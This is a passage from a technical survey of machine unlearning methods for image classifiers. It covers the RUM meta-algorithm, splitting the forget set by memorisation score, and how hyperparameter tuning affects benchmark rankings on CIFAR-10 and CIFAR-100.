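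### RUM: splitting the forget set

If different images suit different methods, one remedy is to divide the forget set and treat each part separately. Zhao and colleagues propose this in RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm. It first sorts the forget set into parts $S_1, \dots, S_K$ with similar memorisation scores. It then chooses a method for each part and applies the methods in turn, each starting from the network that the previous one produced. At step $i$, the retained set temporarily includes the parts still to come:

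$$D_r^{(i)} = D_r \cup S_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup S_K$$

The main test used a forget set of 3,000 images, with 1,000 each from the lowest memorisation scores, those nearest 0.5 and the highest. Splitting this set by memorisation score also makes each forget set smaller and means running the method three times, and either change might help by itself. A control experiment therefore split the same 3,000 images into three parts at random. The table gives the tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining. Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.64.

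| Method | All at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| Best method for each part | – | – | 0.965 |

Random splitting lowered every score, so the gain comes from grouping similar images. The best combination used no method for the low-memorisation part, fine-tuning for the middle part and SalUn for the high part.

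The evidence for splitting the forget set is stronger than the evidence for choosing a method for each part. Splitting raised SalUn's score from 0.731 to 0.887, a gain larger than its uncertainty over three runs. But fine-tuning in sequence scored 0.937 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.052, which includes 0.965. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for all three parts, so mixing methods offered no gain, but splitting still raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

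SalUn did better when applied to the three parts in sequence, partly because the later steps undid damage from the first. Applied to all 3,000 images at once, it left forget accuracy at 40%, compared with 64% for the retrained model. In sequence, the first step still over-forgot the low-memorisation images, but the later steps restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 63%. Skipping the low-memorisation part and using SalUn only on the other two worked better than using it on all three.

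The order of the parts also matters. When SalUn started with the most memorised images, its tug-of-war score barely changed, at 0.881, but a membership inference attack labelled only 33% of the forget set as unseen, compared with 52% in the usual order and 55% for the retrained model.

The score can also hide errors that cancel out, because it uses average accuracy over all 3,000 images. A network that classified 64% of each part correctly would appear to match retraining perfectly on the forget set, even though it had over-forgotten the low part and under-forgotten the high one. Scoring each part separately would reveal these errors.

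Computing time is a more practical objection. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network takes 30 epochs. Fine-tuning takes ten, so using it three times takes as long as retraining. The best combination takes 15 to 20 epochs, not counting the time needed to sort the images. But on CIFAR-100, where training takes 150 epochs, three rounds of NegGrad+ take 15. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the settings at each step to match a retrained model's accuracy, which nobody could do for a real deletion request.

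### Work that builds on RUM

Sorting examples by true memorisation scores would take far more compute than retraining, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment using each example's average confidence during training instead. On CIFAR-10, splitting the forget set this way raised SCRUB's score from 0.802 to 0.945 but lowered SalUn's from 0.859 to 0.737. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, it raised SalUn's score from 0.689 to 0.736. They describe the gains as comparable to those from true memorisation scores, which is accurate for most methods but not for SalUn on CIFAR-10.

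A follow-up paper, *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, studies splitting the forget set by memorisation scores, or substitutes for them, and applying the same method to every part. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* runs fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SalUn inside RUM by default. Most of its scores are therefore for the split versions of these methods, and are not directly comparable with scores from benchmarks such as MUBox that unlearn the whole forget set at once.

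*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), which studies language models, objects to the amount of computation memorisation scores require and argues that RUM ignores how the representation of an individual example changes. The first objection is weaker when average confidence can replace those scores. The second also applies to image classifiers, since RUM sorts the images into groups once and does not check whether the groups still make sense after the first step.

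### Could tuning explain the differences?

Some of the differences may come from settings instead of the forget set, since MUBox kept each method's published ones. Cadet and colleagues ran three searches of 100 configurations for each method and looked for the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{3}\bigl(|\Delta_r| + |\Delta_f| + |\Delta_v|\bigr) + |2a - 1|$$

The table compares results from MUBox and the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues. Both removed random images from CIFAR-10 and used a ResNet-18, but MUBox removed 2% of the training set and Cadet and colleagues removed 10%. In the table, $\Delta_r$, $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_v$ are the accuracy gaps between the unlearned and retrained models on the retained, forget and validation sets, and $a$ is the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack. The validation set contains images held out from training. The time columns give each method's running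 time as a percentage of retraining time.

| Model | Forget accuracy, MUBox (%) | Test accuracy, MUBox (%) | Time, MUBox (%) | Forget accuracy, tuned (%) | Test accuracy, tuned (%) | Time, tuned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100.0 | 93.2 | – | 96 | 85 | – |
| Retrained | 90.1 | 92.9 | 100 | 87 | 87 | 100 |
| CT | 68.2 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 82 | 81 | 5.7 |
| MSG | 87.9 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 85 | 83 | 14.7 |
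| SCRUB | 100.0 | 93.3 | 3 | 85 | 85 | 38.9 |
| SalUn | 98.6 | 92.6 | 8 | 90 | 84 | 5.5 |

SCRUB changes the most. With its original settings it did nothing on a random subset, but with tuned settings it came within two points of retraining on both measures. Its failure on random subsets in MUBox was therefore not inevitable. The tuned version's runtime was also about 13 times as large a share of the retraining time, which gave it much more opportunity to change the network.

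CT and MSG also did worse in MUBox because of their settings. CT transposes the network's weights and then repairs the network with further training. MUBox's version reached only 66.6% accuracy on the retained set, compared with 100% for the tuned version, so the repair was far from finished. On the four forget sets that left every class in the training data, CT's test accuracy in MUBox was between 65.1% and 65.8%, and MSG's was between 82.8% and 84.2%. Losses this constant can hardly come from the forget set. SSD's test accuracy on the same four sets ranged from 50% to 82%, so the forget set clearly matters for SSD.

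Cadet and colleagues rank MSG and CT among the best methods across nine combinations of dataset and network. They sort the methods into three groups on each combination and count how often each one is in the top group. MSG was in the top group eight times and CT seven when methods were judged by how close their accuracies were to the retrained model's. Both were in it all nine times when methods were judged by resistance to a simple attack. SCRUB was in the top group four times by the first measure and five by the second.

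The two benchmarks' results for CT differ less than these rankings suggest. CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 was the only combination on which CT fell into the worst group by accuracy. Its total deviation from the retrained model's accuracies there was 0.14, barely better than the original model's 0.16, which was partly due to the original model having a lower test accuracy than the retrained one. CT ranks highly because it did well on the other datasets and resisted the attack.

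MUBox measures how methods perform with their published settings, while Cadet and colleagues show how well they can perform when the person choosing the settings already knows the right answer. A real user is somewhere in between and might choose settings by practising on a similar forget set, which requires at least one retraining run.

Rankings from one kind of forget set can also influence which baselines are used for another. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses fine-tuning, MSG and CT as strong baselines, the three that Cadet and colleagues recommend. It tests them on random images from the whole training set and on random images from a single class. Cadet and colleagues studied only random images from the whole training set, and they warn that their findings may not generalise to particular classes or difficult images.

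### What the forget set still explains

Zhao and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations, because they tuned each method separately for each forget set. The ranking on CIFAR-10 still changed. SCRUB was well ahead of SalUn on the least memorised images and behind it on the most memorised ones.

But the search may not have included low enough learning rates. SalUn scored 0.774 on the least memorised images, where leaving the network unchanged scored 0.988. With a small enough learning rate, SalUn would hardly have changed the network and would also have scored close to 0.988. The lowest rate tried was 0.005, which was apparently too high for this set, so some of the reversal may still come from the settings.

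The ranking does not always change with the forget set. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ had the highest tug-of-war score on all three memorisation sets. Partohaghighi and colleagues found SalUn closer to retraining than SCRUB under random, class-specific and adversarial deletion on CIFAR-10, but inconsistencies in their results make this weak evidence.

The forget set affects both which methods can work and how strongly they should act, and tuning cannot remove this effect. Retraining brings forget accuracy to zero for a whole class but leaves it close to test accuracy for a random subset, so the right settings for one will usually be wrong for the other. Tuning also cannot fix a method that only suppresses a class's output when the forget set covers just part of that class.

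A fairer comparison would give every method the same search over settings on every forget set, including settings that leave the network almost unchanged. This would take a lot of computation. Cadet and colleagues needed 5,580 unlearned networks to compare 18 methods on one dataset and network with one kind of forget set. Doing the same for all five of MUBox's forget sets would take 27,900.
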